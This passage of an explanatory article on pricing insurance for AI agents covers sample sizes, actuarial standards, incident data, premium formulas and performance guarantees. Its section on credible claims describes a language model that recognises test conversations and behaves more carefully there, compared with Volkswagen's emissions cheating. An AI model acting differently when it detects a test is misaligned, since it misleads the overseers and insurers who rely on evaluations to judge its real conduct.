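where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 10.9. The 5,000 trials are worth about 459 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.65%, or 6,500 failures per million uses.

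Writing more versions of the same 50 scenarios would hardly help, because with this correlation the effective sample can never exceed 500. If the vendor instead spread its 5,000 trials over 500 scenarios, with ten versions of each, they would be equivalent to about 2,600 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.11%. An underwriter should therefore ask how many different scenarios the test covered, as well as how many trials it included.

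The correction is approximate. A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, because all the results are the same, so the underwriter has to take a value from tests in which some trials failed, or assume one. In the worst case, where every version of a scenario gives the same result, the 5,000 trials count as only 50 independent trials and the bound is 5.8%.

The same arithmetic applies to audits, which often rely on small samples. Suppose an auditor checks 25 of the travel company's large refunds and finds that an employee reviewed every one. The upper bound on the share that nobody reviewed is still about 11%. If the audit report gives only an opinion, without the sample size, the underwriter cannot calculate that bound.

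Repeated testing can make the bound on the failure rate meaningless. If the true failure rate is 0.06%, about one in 20 tests of 5,000 trials each will show no failures by luck. A vendor that ran 20 such tests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and it could submit only that one.

An underwriter can learn little about rare disasters even from an honest test of this size. In the earlier example, the travel company had a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 loss. If its agent handles 100,000 conversations a year, that is one such loss in every 5 million conversations. A tester would need about 15 million independent trials without such a loss to show that the rate is no higher than that. The underwriter can use 5,000 trials to estimate the rate of everyday errors, but has to infer the chance of a disaster from those errors, from red teaming and from the limits on what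 the agent can do.

### Six conditions for a credible claim

An actuary needs more than a large sample to predict losses from a test result. The table lists six conditions and two common reasons they aren't met: the system is updated after the test, or it behaves differently when tested.

| Condition | What the travel company needs to show | Effect of an update | Effect of different behaviour in tests |
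|---|---|---|---|
| Defined scope and version | Which model, instructions, tools and limits the tester examined | Customers use a version outside the report | The report describes conduct that customers do not see |
| Representative tests | A mix of cases like the real one | New features bring requests that the test left out | Realistic requests still get unrealistic responses |
| Measured error rate | Failures out of a known number of trials, with a bound | The old count belongs to the old version | The rate is too low, by an unknown amount |
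| Reproducibility | A second tester finds a similar rate | The old version may no longer be available | Two testers can agree on the same wrong rate |
| Shown link to losses | Agents with worse scores have had more or larger claims | Past claims came from older versions | A good score may reflect skill at spotting tests |
| Validity over time | The result should hold for the policy period | Any change may end its validity | A new version may spot tests more often, so scores improve when conduct does not |

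A language model can recognise a test from clues such as invented customer names or a payment tool that never moves money, and act more carefully than usual. A manufacturer can also build this in deliberately, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. Suppose the travel company's agent recognises 90% of test conversations and never fails in those. Only 500 of the 5,000 clean trials then provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the upper bound on its normal failure rate is 0.6% instead of 0.06%. More trials would reduce the random error but not this bias. A better check is to have the same people grade a sample of real transcripts and see whether the failure rate is higher there.

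After an update, the old results may still be useful evidence. Actuaries regularly borrow data from similar risks and have a procedure for doing so. Under No. 25, they should use only data with similar characteristics and exclude any they cannot adjust to be similar enough. If the travel company has changed only the agent's greeting, the old test probably deserves nearly full weight. If the developer has replaced the foundation model, it may deserve almost none. Without the old data, a retest of 500 clean, independent trials would give the new version an upper bound of 0.6%, ten times the original figure.

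The link to losses is the hardest condition to meet. Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that underwriters need a validated link between something observable about an AI system and the frequency and cost of losses, and that this link must hold across a whole portfolio. He has not seen anyone demonstrate one publicly. He also points out that a system's measured hallucination rate depends on who runs the test, which questions they use, which version they test, and the business it serves. This also makes the rate harder to reproduce.

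Demonstrating part of the chain might take less data than the 1,082-claim standard requires. Suppose a carrier insures 500 companies whose agents passed a test and 500 whose agents failed, and the true yearly chances of loss are 1% and 3%. In one year it should see about 5 claims from the first group and 15 from the second. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about 4.5 a year, so a gap of 10 would probably become clear within two or three years. That would be enough data to show that the test separates better risks from worse ones, but not to set a price for either group.

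A carrier can find out whether agents that failed a test cause more claims only if it insures some of them. It also needs many policies. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, Armilla's underwriting draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Even if Armilla had insured 500 of those systems, a 2% loss rate would produce only about ten claims a year.

### What US actuarial standards require

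The Actuarial Standards Board writes the standards of practice for actuaries in the United States. Four of them apply when an actuary prices AI cover using someone else's test. An underwriter who is not an actuary can quote a price without following them.

No. 25, on credibility, requires the actuary to choose a procedure that should give reasonable results, suits its purpose and is practical. It does not require 1,082 claims or any particular formula, and its appendix describes the classical and Bühlmann methods only for information. An actuary may also use judgement, without a rigorous mathematical model, to give a record full, partial or no credibility. A Z of 0.3 for an AI test could therefore comply with the standard even if nobody had calculated it. The actuary must also consider whether the data combine dissimilar groups. For the travel company, that is a reason to analyse disputed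 refunds separately from routine requests.

Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23* (2016), which covers data quality, an actuary should consider whether data are current, consistent and sufficient, what limitations they have, and how any sampling was done. The standard calls for a review, meaning a check for obvious problems, unless the actuary judges one unnecessary or impractical. It does not require an audit, or require the actuary to determine whether the data are "falsified or intentionally misleading". Whoever supplied the data remains responsible for their accuracy. An actuary who suspects significant defects should find out what checks have been done, if practical, and arrange a fuller review if one is needed. If the data are too poor to use, the actuary should get better data, do only the part of the job the data can support, or decline the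 job.

No. 23 defines data as numerical or classification information, which would include a failure rate but not an auditor's general opinion that controls are adequate. Such an opinion probably counts as "other information", which an actuary may rely on unless it is apparent that the information is unsuitable.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, which took effect in October 2020, covers the models that actuaries use to make estimates, not the AI systems being insured. A tool that converted AI test scores into expected losses would count as such a model. An actuary who uses another firm's model and has limited ability to see how it works must disclose that reliance and make a reasonable attempt to understand the model's purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limitations. When deciding how far to rely on outside experts, the actuary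 may consider whether the model has been certified against an industry standard. The actuary must also validate the model's output, for example by comparing it with past results, though few exist for most AI cover.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), on communication, makes actuaries responsible for everything in their reports unless they state that they relied on someone else. In that case, they should explain how far they relied on that source and whether they checked that its information was reasonable. If another party chose an important assumption and the actuary could not judge it without substantial extra work, they should disclose that too. Actuaries must also disclose their own financial or organizational ties to the subject if these are not apparent. The rules on reliance do not require them to find out who paid the laboratory that tested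 an AI system.

The versions described here appear to be current, although No. 41 may change soon. The Actuarial Standards Board was consulting on a new text until June 1, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' March announcement, *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026). The board's *ASB Annual Report 2025* lists no revision of the other three by number, but it mentions nine unnamed standards in development.

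Under these rules, a vendor could send the travel company a false test report, and an actuary could use it to set a price after a reasonable review and full disclosure. The price would be wrong even though the actuary had followed the rules. The carrier therefore needs some other protection against false evidence, such as an assessor who gains nothing if the system passes.

### What the incident and lawsuit data cover

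Some public data on harm from AI exists, but it is poorly suited to pricing the travel company's policy. In September 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research organization, published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on databases of incidents and lawsuits. Hinton (2026) reports the main counts in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

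| Source | Generative AI cases | Largest category | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 713 incidents | 599 (84%) involve misinformation or deepfakes | 114 |
| Database of AI Litigation | 249 lawsuits | 150 (60%) allege intellectual property violations or improper training | 99 |

The two sources differ greatly because cases enter them in different ways. Public incident records depend on someone noticing an event and reporting it. A deepfake of a politician is likely to attract attention, but a customer wrongly denied a refund may tell nobody. RAND also warns that the incidents have not all been fully confirmed. A lawsuit requires someone with a legal claim, an identifiable defendant and enough money at stake to justify the cost. Copyright owners suing a large developer often have all three. Disputes that companies settle before anyone sues do not appear among the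 lawsuits.

*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that businesses that deploy AI "barely register in the data yet". Their losses may be rare, or they may be small, private or recorded as something else, and the data cannot show which. Neither the count of 249 lawsuits nor the count of 713 incidents includes the number of AI systems in use, so an actuary cannot calculate a loss rate from either. Dividing the first count by the second would not show how often an incident leads to a lawsuit, because most of the lawsuits are about how developers built their models, while most of the incidents are about what people did with them.

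Lawsuit counts also depend on definitions. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes a report that found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times as many as in the database RAND used. Patent and copyright claims made up only 23% of these lawsuits. The number of new cases grew by 59% in 2023–2024 and 137% in 2024–2025. The use of AI was also growing quickly, so an insurer could not conclude from the increase in cases that AI was becoming more dangerous.

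Insurers' claims files contain losses that never reach a newspaper or a court, so they should be better evidence. But Allianz Commercial, a large business insurer, says that most insurers are not yet set up to track claims involving AI. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, while AI does not reach the top 20 in claims data. Many AI losses appear as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims. Some are hard to identify because employees use AI tools without approval and leave no record. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, thinks the confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but insurers cannot tell how many other losses there are if they cannot identify them.

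Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that would combine public incidents with insurers' private records. They also want the US standards agency, NIST, to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. They cite the Closed Claims Project as one precedent, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Pooled claims can reveal common causes of harm even when nobody knows how many operations went well. To set prices, insurers would also need to record how many AI systems they cover and how much work those systems do.

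### Rating a risk with few past losses

Trout and colleagues doubt that better records would solve the problem. Insurers normally enter a new market by offering limited cover, then expand it as they collect data on losses and their estimates improve. The report argues that this will not work for the most advanced AI because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so the systems will be out of date by the time an insurer has collected useful data on them.

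This is a good argument against waiting for 1,082 claims, but a less convincing one against using loss data at all. Task length measures what agents can do, and a particular agent's losses won't necessarily double when it does. The travel company's refund agent may get a new model every few months, but if it keeps the same $500 limit and the same access to the payment system, last year's refund claims will still be informative. Differences between systems may also last longer than the overall loss rate. If agents without spending limits cost three times as much to insure last year as agents with them, they will probably still cost more after an update, even if both groups have improved. The lead author's employer, which sells AI cover, also has a commercial interest in tests replacing loss records.

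Nuclear power is the best-known case of insurers rating a technology with almost no losses to study. When American insurers formed pools to cover reactor accidents in the 1950s, no full-scale commercial nuclear plant had operated in the country. The insurers relied largely on engineering judgement about factors such as a reactor's type, size and containment, and the population nearby. They also limited their potential losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers covered up to $60 million of liability per plant, and the federal government covered up to $500 million more.

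The insurers also had a way to correct a premium that turned out to be too high. They put a large part of each premium into a reserve and, if losses had been low, returned what was left after ten years. The first major test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for which the pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

The precedent shows that insurers can offer cover before they have a loss table, but not that their prices were accurate. If 1,000 reactor-years passed without a major accident, the arithmetic used for tests would give an upper bound of 0.3% a year on each reactor's accident rate. That record could be consistent with a true rate of one accident in 500 reactor-years or one in 50,000, and the right premiums for those two rates would differ by a factor of 100.

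Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Working through a scenario can help an insurer estimate how much a disaster would cost, but it helps much less in estimating how often to expect one.

The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic about AI cover. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that concerns about its insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect it to develop like cyber insurance, which started small and grew into a US market worth $16.6 billion. They may well be right about growth, but insurers in a large market can still misprice risks for years.

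Insurers of AI can watch a system fail thousands of times without harming anyone, which the nuclear pools could not do with reactors. But a reactor inspected in January was still much the same machine in December, and there were few enough plants for engineers to visit each one. An AI insurer could imitate the pools by setting low limits, starting with a cautious premium and refunding part of it if losses stayed low. It would have to decide on the refund much sooner than ten years, though, because by then the travel company would have replaced its agent many times.

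## How test results become a premium

An underwriter who accepts the travel company's test results still has to turn them into a price. Trout and colleagues offer a formula for this, which they call schematic:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is how much the buyer uses the agent, probability is the chance that a single use leads to a costly failure, and severity is what such a failure costs. The product of these three is the expected loss. The next three factors adjust it for the agent's design, the industry it works in and the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Dividing the result by 1 minus the margin makes the insurer's profit a fixed share of the premium.

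Suppose the travel company has grown, and its agent now handles 2 million conversations a year. One conversation in 100,000 leads to a failure that someone could claim for, at an average cost of $5,000. (All the inputs are invented.)

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claimable failures a year | 2,000,000 / 100,000 | 20 |
| Expected loss | 20 × $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Good safeguards | × 0.9 | $90,000 |
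| Riskier sector than average | × 1.3 | $117,000 |
| Accumulation | × 1.25 | $146,250 |
| 10% profit margin | / 0.9 | $162,500 |

The premium comes to about eight cents a conversation.

### Where the terms come from

Public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost, so they are little help in estimating severity. Trout and colleagues suggest using insurers' private records and the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI. For example, a chatbot that gives bad financial advice should cost about as much as an employee who gives the same advice. Red teaming can help estimate the upper end of the range of losses.

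The premium is proportional to the probability of failure, which insurers estimate from performance evaluations. If a second tester finds three failures per 100,000 conversations instead of one, the premium triples to $487,500.

A test of ordinary size cannot measure a rate this low. Even 5,000 independent trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 60 failures per 100,000, and at that rate the premium would be $9.75 million. Lowering the bound to one per 100,000 would take 300,000 such trials. The underwriter therefore has to give the test result a credibility weight before putting it into the formula.

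Insurers usually measure exposure by a company's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues call these measures crude, because a large firm may use AI only to summarise internal documents while a small one runs its whole customer service on it. They would prefer to measure use directly, for example by counting calls to the model, much as some car insurers record how far a customer drives. Light users would then stop subsidising heavy ones.

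The system factor covers design features that affect risk in ways that are hard to quantify. In areas prone to wildfire, property insurers similarly consider the slope of the land, the wind and how close the brush is to the building. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Trout and colleagues also want the discount for a safeguard to depend on how well it works. Some defences against malicious instructions are built into the agent's architecture and give firm guarantees, while others only look for suspicious text, which an inventive attacker can disguise.

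An underwriter can easily count a safeguard twice. If the tester ran the agent with its reply filter switched on, the measured failure rate already includes the filter's benefit, and a discount for the filter would count that benefit again. A discount makes more sense for something the test did not cover, such as staff who can shut the agent down at night. The sector factor also counts risk twice if the $5,000 average came from claims against travel companies, because that average already reflects the risks of the travel business.

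### What the formula omits

The formula omits the carrier's expenses, such as the broker's commission and the cost of handling claims. If these were 25% of the premium, on top of the 10% margin, the divisor would be 0.65 and the premium would be $225,000.

The formula also leaves out deductibles and limits, and their effect can't be worked out from an average cost. It gives the same premium to any two companies that each expect 20 failures a year at an average of $5,000. Suppose every failure at the first company costs exactly $5,000, while at the second, nine in ten cost $500 and the rest cost $45,500. With a $5,000 deductible on each claim, the carrier would pay the first company nothing and the second about $81,000 a year.

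Finally, the accumulation factor is the only part of the formula that reflects the cost of the capital a carrier must hold against bad years. Two agents with the same expected loss can require very different amounts of capital.

These omissions are reasonable in a schematic formula, and an actuary would know to add most of what is missing. A harder problem is that the formula requires a rate of claimable failures, while a test counts failures of every kind.

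### Performance guarantees at Munich Re

Munich Re's aiSure avoids much of that problem by insuring the test measure itself. It pays when a system misses an agreed threshold on a chosen metric. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation to actuaries by Munich Re's underwriting lead for AI in North America, describes this as insuring "the risk of errors above expectation".

The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* gives the example of a fraud-detection model that catches only 80% of fraudulent transactions in one month because the data have changed since the test. The user loses twice as much to fraud as it anticipated, which implies that it expected the model to catch 90%.

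Suppose the vendor guarantees that the model will miss no more than 15% of frauds. If its true miss rate is still 10% and a customer sees 100 frauds a month, the model will break the guarantee in about 4% of months by chance alone. If the customer sees 1,000 frauds a month, the chance of this in a given month is less than one in a million. With a large customer, then, the premium pays almost entirely for the risk that the true miss rate has risen.

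Prosiegel distinguishes two ways this can happen. In covariate shift, the model starts to receive different inputs, for example when a shop begins selling in a new country. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, such as when criminals adopt a spending pattern that used to be innocent.

Munich Re evaluates a system in two steps, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its staff first examine how the developer built the model, including whether the training data were representative, and how the developer monitors and updates it. They then use past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. According to Prosiegel's presentation, they also look at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Emerj, a firm that publishes interviews about business uses of AI, reports that they use this work to estimate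 a probability distribution for the metric, from which they set the threshold. Munich Re's Michael Berger told Computer Weekly that the method works on any black-box model but depends on the customer's cooperation and transparency.

Munich Re also refers readers to two research papers on estimating failure rates. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration between Munich Re and the University of Oxford, covers models that predict a number. For example, a model that values watches might come with a guarantee that it will be within 10% of the sale price. The insurer could check 1,000 past valuations not used in training and find that 30 of them missed by more than 10%.

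Conformal prediction normally starts with a confidence level and finds the margin of error needed to achieve it. Singh and colleagues instead fix the margin and find the confidence level. In the simplest version of the technique, 30 failures in 1,000 tests give an estimated failure probability of (30 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or 3.1%. The extra 1 makes the estimate slightly more cautious. They prove that their estimate is no lower than the true failure probability. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (2024) extends the method to models that sort cases into categories.

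Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds on average and assumes that future cases resemble past ones. It is a sound way to estimate the model's current failure rate, but it does not help estimate the chance of drift, which is most of what the policy covers for a large customer.

Some policies pay the actual loss. In one of Munich Re's examples, a vendor guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and the policy pays the amount lost whenever the model misses one. Other insurers are trying parametric cover, which the Geneva Association describes as paying a preset amount when a specific AI failure occurs. A preset payment is quicker to settle but may be more or less than the buyer lost. Munich Re says its cover does not require anyone to be legally liable.

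The level of the guarantee affects what the buyer is paying for. If a model misses 100 frauds a month at $400 each, an insurer that pays for every miss must charge at least $40,000 a month to cover the claims. With a 15% threshold, the insurer would pay only in unusually bad months. The podcast Data Science Conversations lists a 100% guarantee for a system that finds faults in solar panels and a 99.9% guarantee for card-fraud prevention. Guarantees this high resemble a service contract for routine errors as much as insurance against unexpected losses.

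Several companies have bought or sold such guarantees:

- Barker uses AI to value luxury assets that borrowers offer as collateral. It pays the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers Barker's liability under that warranty.
- MKIII sells credit unions a model for deciding on loans. Munich Re covers losses from prediction errors, drift and changes in borrowers' behaviour.
- TWAICE estimates the health of electric-car batteries without manual testing. Munich Re backs its accuracy guarantee, as Carrier Management (2022) reported.
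- Mosaic, a specialist insurer, began selling aiSure cover to AI vendors in February 2026, with limits of up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. Its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that it sets the threshold separately for each risk.

Munich Re's *aiSure* product page names ten customers and partners but gives no thresholds, premiums or claims paid, so outsiders cannot tell how well the company's estimates have matched its losses.

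A missed fraud has a known dollar value, and so does an overvalued watch once somebody sells it. The travel company could agree on a maximum rate of wrong answers, but most wrong answers cost nothing and a few could lead to a lawsuit. If a policy paid a fixed sum for each wrong answer, the payouts would rarely match the company's losses.

### Pricing each recorded run

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to connect an agent's behaviour to losses more directly. They propose a method called trace-economic underwriting, which prices each recorded run of an agent. The record, or trace, lists the agent's messages and software tool use in order. They reason that the same model can be harmless when it looks up a booking but expensive when it edits a payment database.

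A program sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on five features:

- how hard the action is to reverse
- how much it could affect
- how uncertain the agent is
- when in the run it happens
- how clearly the log would connect it to a loss

The first feature multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The score for the whole run is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average score of the worst fifth of actions. An S-shaped curve converts this score into the probability of a claim.

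The expected claim for one run is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)],

where p is the probability of a claim, v is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share of the loss that the user keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. The expression in brackets is what remains after the deductible, up to the limit, and E means its average over the possible sizes of loss. If a run has a 2% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, with v = 0.8, ρ = 0.1, a $1,000 deductible and a high limit, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $4,000, or $57.60.

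The premium also includes a charge for the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In one example, an agent repairs some code and then runs an update on a live database, with $29,200 at stake. Under the rules, this run has a 22% chance of failure and a premium of $12,324. An engineer's review costs $80 under the method's default assumptions, so it makes sense to stop the agent and ask an engineer. Xu and colleagues intend the scores to trigger such reviews.

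The price is sensitive to small choices in the rules. The worked example treats only the worst of the ten actions as the tail, but the worst fifth would be two actions. Averaging those two would reduce the estimated chance of failure from 22% to about 13%.

In a simulation of 25,000 runs, the average pricing error was $17,700 when every run had the same price. Pricing from traces reduced the error to $569.

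The simulation made this task much easier than it would be for an insurer. For each run, Xu and colleagues drew a hidden probability of failure and generated the features of the agent's actions from it, with a little random noise. The correct price was that probability multiplied by the average loss for that kind of task, so the pricing method had to recover a probability that the researchers had used to generate its data. The method ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.948, but nobody knows whether a real agent's actions predict its chance of causing a loss nearly so well.

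The single flat price was also a weak baseline. In the scenarios, the expected claim under full cover was about $300 for document work and $75,200 for financial work. An insurer could remove some of the error just by asking what the agent does.

Xu and colleagues also used real traces, mostly from coding agents. They tested whether the method could distinguish failed runs from successful ones on 5,000 of these traces. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The trace method scored 0.637, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tools scored 0.676.

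Even the AUC of 0.637 is hard to interpret. The raw trace score reached only 0.548, and Xu and colleagues say their model adds just a two-parameter curve to it. AUC depends only on how the score ranks the runs, and such a curve cannot improve that ranking, so the higher figure must come from some further information. Failure in this test also meant an unsolved coding task, which may not have cost anyone money.

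The method may work worse for the travel company. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the relationship could reverse, because some runs failed when a policy stopped the agent from acting. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund, for example, may only read a booking and send a polite message.

No claims data existed for the real traces, so the researchers assigned dollar losses using their own rules. An expert reviewed 300 of the resulting labels and accepted 295 unchanged, but the review sheet already contained suggested answers, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. The expert gave a plain "yes" to the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases, and at least a partial yes in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not confirm the size of the losses. The same limitation applies to their finding that intervening in risky runs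 cut the worst losses on 1,000 real traces by 72%, because those losses also came from the rules.

The loss formula is still useful, because an insurer using it must state its assumptions about causation, deductibles and limits separately. The $569 figure is very weak evidence of how accurately anyone could price a real agent. Xu and colleagues present their results as a way to compare policies, and say that insurers should not use them as final rates.

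One of their simulations also supports the point about capital. Premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of trials when they included a modest charge for the worst losses, and in 79.8% when that charge was more than three times as high, although fewer customers then bought cover. The simulated insurer had good information about each agent, but that was not enough to keep it solvent. A real insurer would do better because it could draw on outside capital or reinsurance, which the simulated one lacked.

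### Accuracy and the worst losses

An accurate model can still be expensive to insure, because accuracy counts every error equally. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021, since revised using data from as late as 2026) studies models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer.

These models give each case a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the model raises an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer missed cancers and more false alarms. Let a false alarm cost K and a missed cancer cost L. If a patient has a probability p of cancer, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)K and silence has an expected cost of pL. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

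p > K / (K + L).

If a missed cancer costs 82 times as much as a false alarm, the model should raise an alarm whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 1/83, or about 1.2%. An operator who maximises accuracy sets the cut-off at 50%, whatever the costs.

Costs vary from one situation to another, and an insurer worries most about the worst ones. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore look for the threshold that minimises the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios. They prove that any other threshold increases this loss by at least

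½ × m × (distance between the thresholds)²,

where m measures how sharply the loss curve bends. The curve is lowest at the best threshold and bends upwards on both sides, so a small departure may cost little, but the minimum penalty quadruples when the distance doubles. The result holds for a broad class of yes-or-no models, and it does not depend on the cost figures in their case study.

The case study's results call for more caution. Maximising accuracy raises the worst-case loss by 77% in routine breast screening and by 297% in diagnostic testing, where more patients have cancer. But only 0.8% of the women in the screening example have cancer, so a model can be more than 99% accurate by classifying almost everyone as healthy. The accuracy-maximising threshold flags about five women out of 50,000 and finds 1% of the cancers. The 77% increase therefore comes from a threshold that no screening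 service would accept. The diagnostic comparison is more realistic, although the accuracy-maximising threshold still finds only 61% of cancers, against 98% at the risk-based threshold.

A threshold that minimises the average loss also does poorly, with only 16% of cancers detected in screening. Detection is this low because the model counts follow-up costs and paid claims, but not the harm to patients who never claim. The cheapest threshold for an insurer may therefore be far from the safest for patients.

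The travel company should report each type of error separately. An accuracy score counts a wrongly paid refund and a wrongful refusal as one mistake each, but only the refusal is likely to bring a lawsuit.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also include a charge for capital in their premium:

premium = (1 + μ) × expected claims + r × (average claims in the worst 5% of cases − expected claims).

They set μ, which covers expenses and profit, at 15%, and r, the yearly cost of holding capital, at 6%. Suppose the travel company's expected claims are $100,000. If claims would average $400,000 in the worst 5% of years, the premium is $115,000 + $18,000, or $133,000. If they would average $1.5 million, the premium is $199,000. The carrier could not work out which premium to charge from a test that measured only the average failure rate.

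### From a failure to a paid claim

In the screening example, the model misses 131 cancers a year at the risk-based threshold. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that 2% of missed cancers result in a payment, which gives about 2.6 paid claims a year. If the true share were 1% or 4%, the number of claims would halve or double without any change in the model.

They have decent grounds for the 2%, which is consistent with published research on medical malpractice. But that research concerns human doctors, and patients or juries may react differently to a machine. The travel company's insurer has much less evidence to work from.

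In the earlier example, the travel company's agent made 590 errors in every 100,000 conversations, or 11,800 errors a year at 2 million conversations. The premium of $162,500 allowed for 20 claims, or one for every 590 errors. The table uses invented shares to show one way that so few errors could become claims.

| Stage | Share that reaches it | Number a year | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
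| The agent makes an error | | 11,800 | Performance evaluation |
| The error costs the customer money | 10% | 1,180 | Staff review of transcripts |
| The customer notices and complains | 20% | 236 | Complaint records |
| The customer seeks compensation that the company disputes | 25% | 59 | Legal department's files |
| The policy covers the claim and it exceeds the deductible | 33% | 20 | Insurer's claims files |

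A performance evaluation measures only the first row. If each of the four shares were one and a half times as large, there would be about 100 claims and the premium would be $823,000. If each were two-thirds as large, there would be about four claims and the premium would be $32,000. Running another 100,000 test conversations would not narrow that range.

The shares are also averages over very different errors. Of the 590 errors, 90 came from routine requests and 500 from disputed refunds. Eliminating the routine errors would reduce the agent's error rate by 15%, but it wouldn't reduce the carrier's losses if all the claims came from disputed refunds. An update could even increase claims while reducing errors, if the remaining errors were more serious.

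Trout and colleagues put a claimable failure rate into their formula without saying how to derive it from a test score. Xu and colleagues fill this gap with rules, and Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki use a figure from malpractice. Munich Re largely avoids the problem by guaranteeing against errors with an obvious price. Its guarantees link tests to payments most soundly, but they cover a narrower set of losses.

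An underwriter could apply the same idea to part of the travel company's policy. When the agent pays a refund it should have refused, the payment log records the exact loss. The underwriter could therefore use a test of wrongly paid refunds to price that loss fairly directly. Customer lawsuits would need a separate price, with a larger allowance for uncertainty.

Insurers would collect the missing evidence for lawsuits faster by starting from claims than by starting from errors. Staff who reviewed 10,000 random transcripts would find about 59 errors, and at one claim per 590 errors, probably none of those would lead to a claim. A carrier could instead identify the type of error behind each of the 20 claims, then use a sample of ordinary transcripts to estimate how often that type occurs. Dividing the number of claims caused by each type of error by the estimated number of errors of that type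 would give a rough claim rate. To do this for many policyholders, the carrier would need their transcripts from before the claim as well as their test results, but the travel company deletes its transcripts after 30 days.

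## What cyber insurance shows about whether checked controls predict losses

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures. For more than two decades, its underwriters have asked applicants about their safeguards, and some insurance firms have compared the answers with later claims. No other type of insurance for a digital risk has such a long record.

Early cyber underwriters relied on annual questionnaires and occasional audits. A questionnaire can cover matters inside the company, such as whether staff have practised restoring files from a backup. Trout and colleagues report that over the past decade underwriters have turned to external scans, which examine the computers a company exposes to the internet. A scan can detect an outdated mail server within minutes and without the company's help, but it can't test whether the backups work.

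Some insurers now repeat the scan throughout the policy period and warn the customer about new weaknesses. Others have agreements with cloud providers, which can see the security settings inside a customer's account. These methods have made small policies cheaper to sell, but underwriters still examine large companies by hand.

### Questionnaire answers and later claims

Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, matched companies' answers to its security questionnaire with its US claims records from November 2020 to November 2021. It published the results in 2023 in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. For each yes-or-no question, it divided the rate of cyber events among companies that answered no by the rate among companies that answered yes. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the safeguard had events twice as often.

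| Safeguard | Ratio | Companies that have it | Event rate with it | Event rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every machine ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Software that limits administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12% |
| Advanced security software on each device | 2.23 | 82% | 7.9% | 18% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 5.0% | 11% |
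| Yearly test of whether staff fall for fake emails | 1.76 | 89% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% | 7.6% | 12% |

The event rates in the last two columns are estimates. Marsh McLennan gives an overall event rate of 9.6%. If a share s of companies has a safeguard with ratio R, the event rate among those companies is

9.6% / (s + (1 − s)R),

assuming that all the figures describe the same group of companies.

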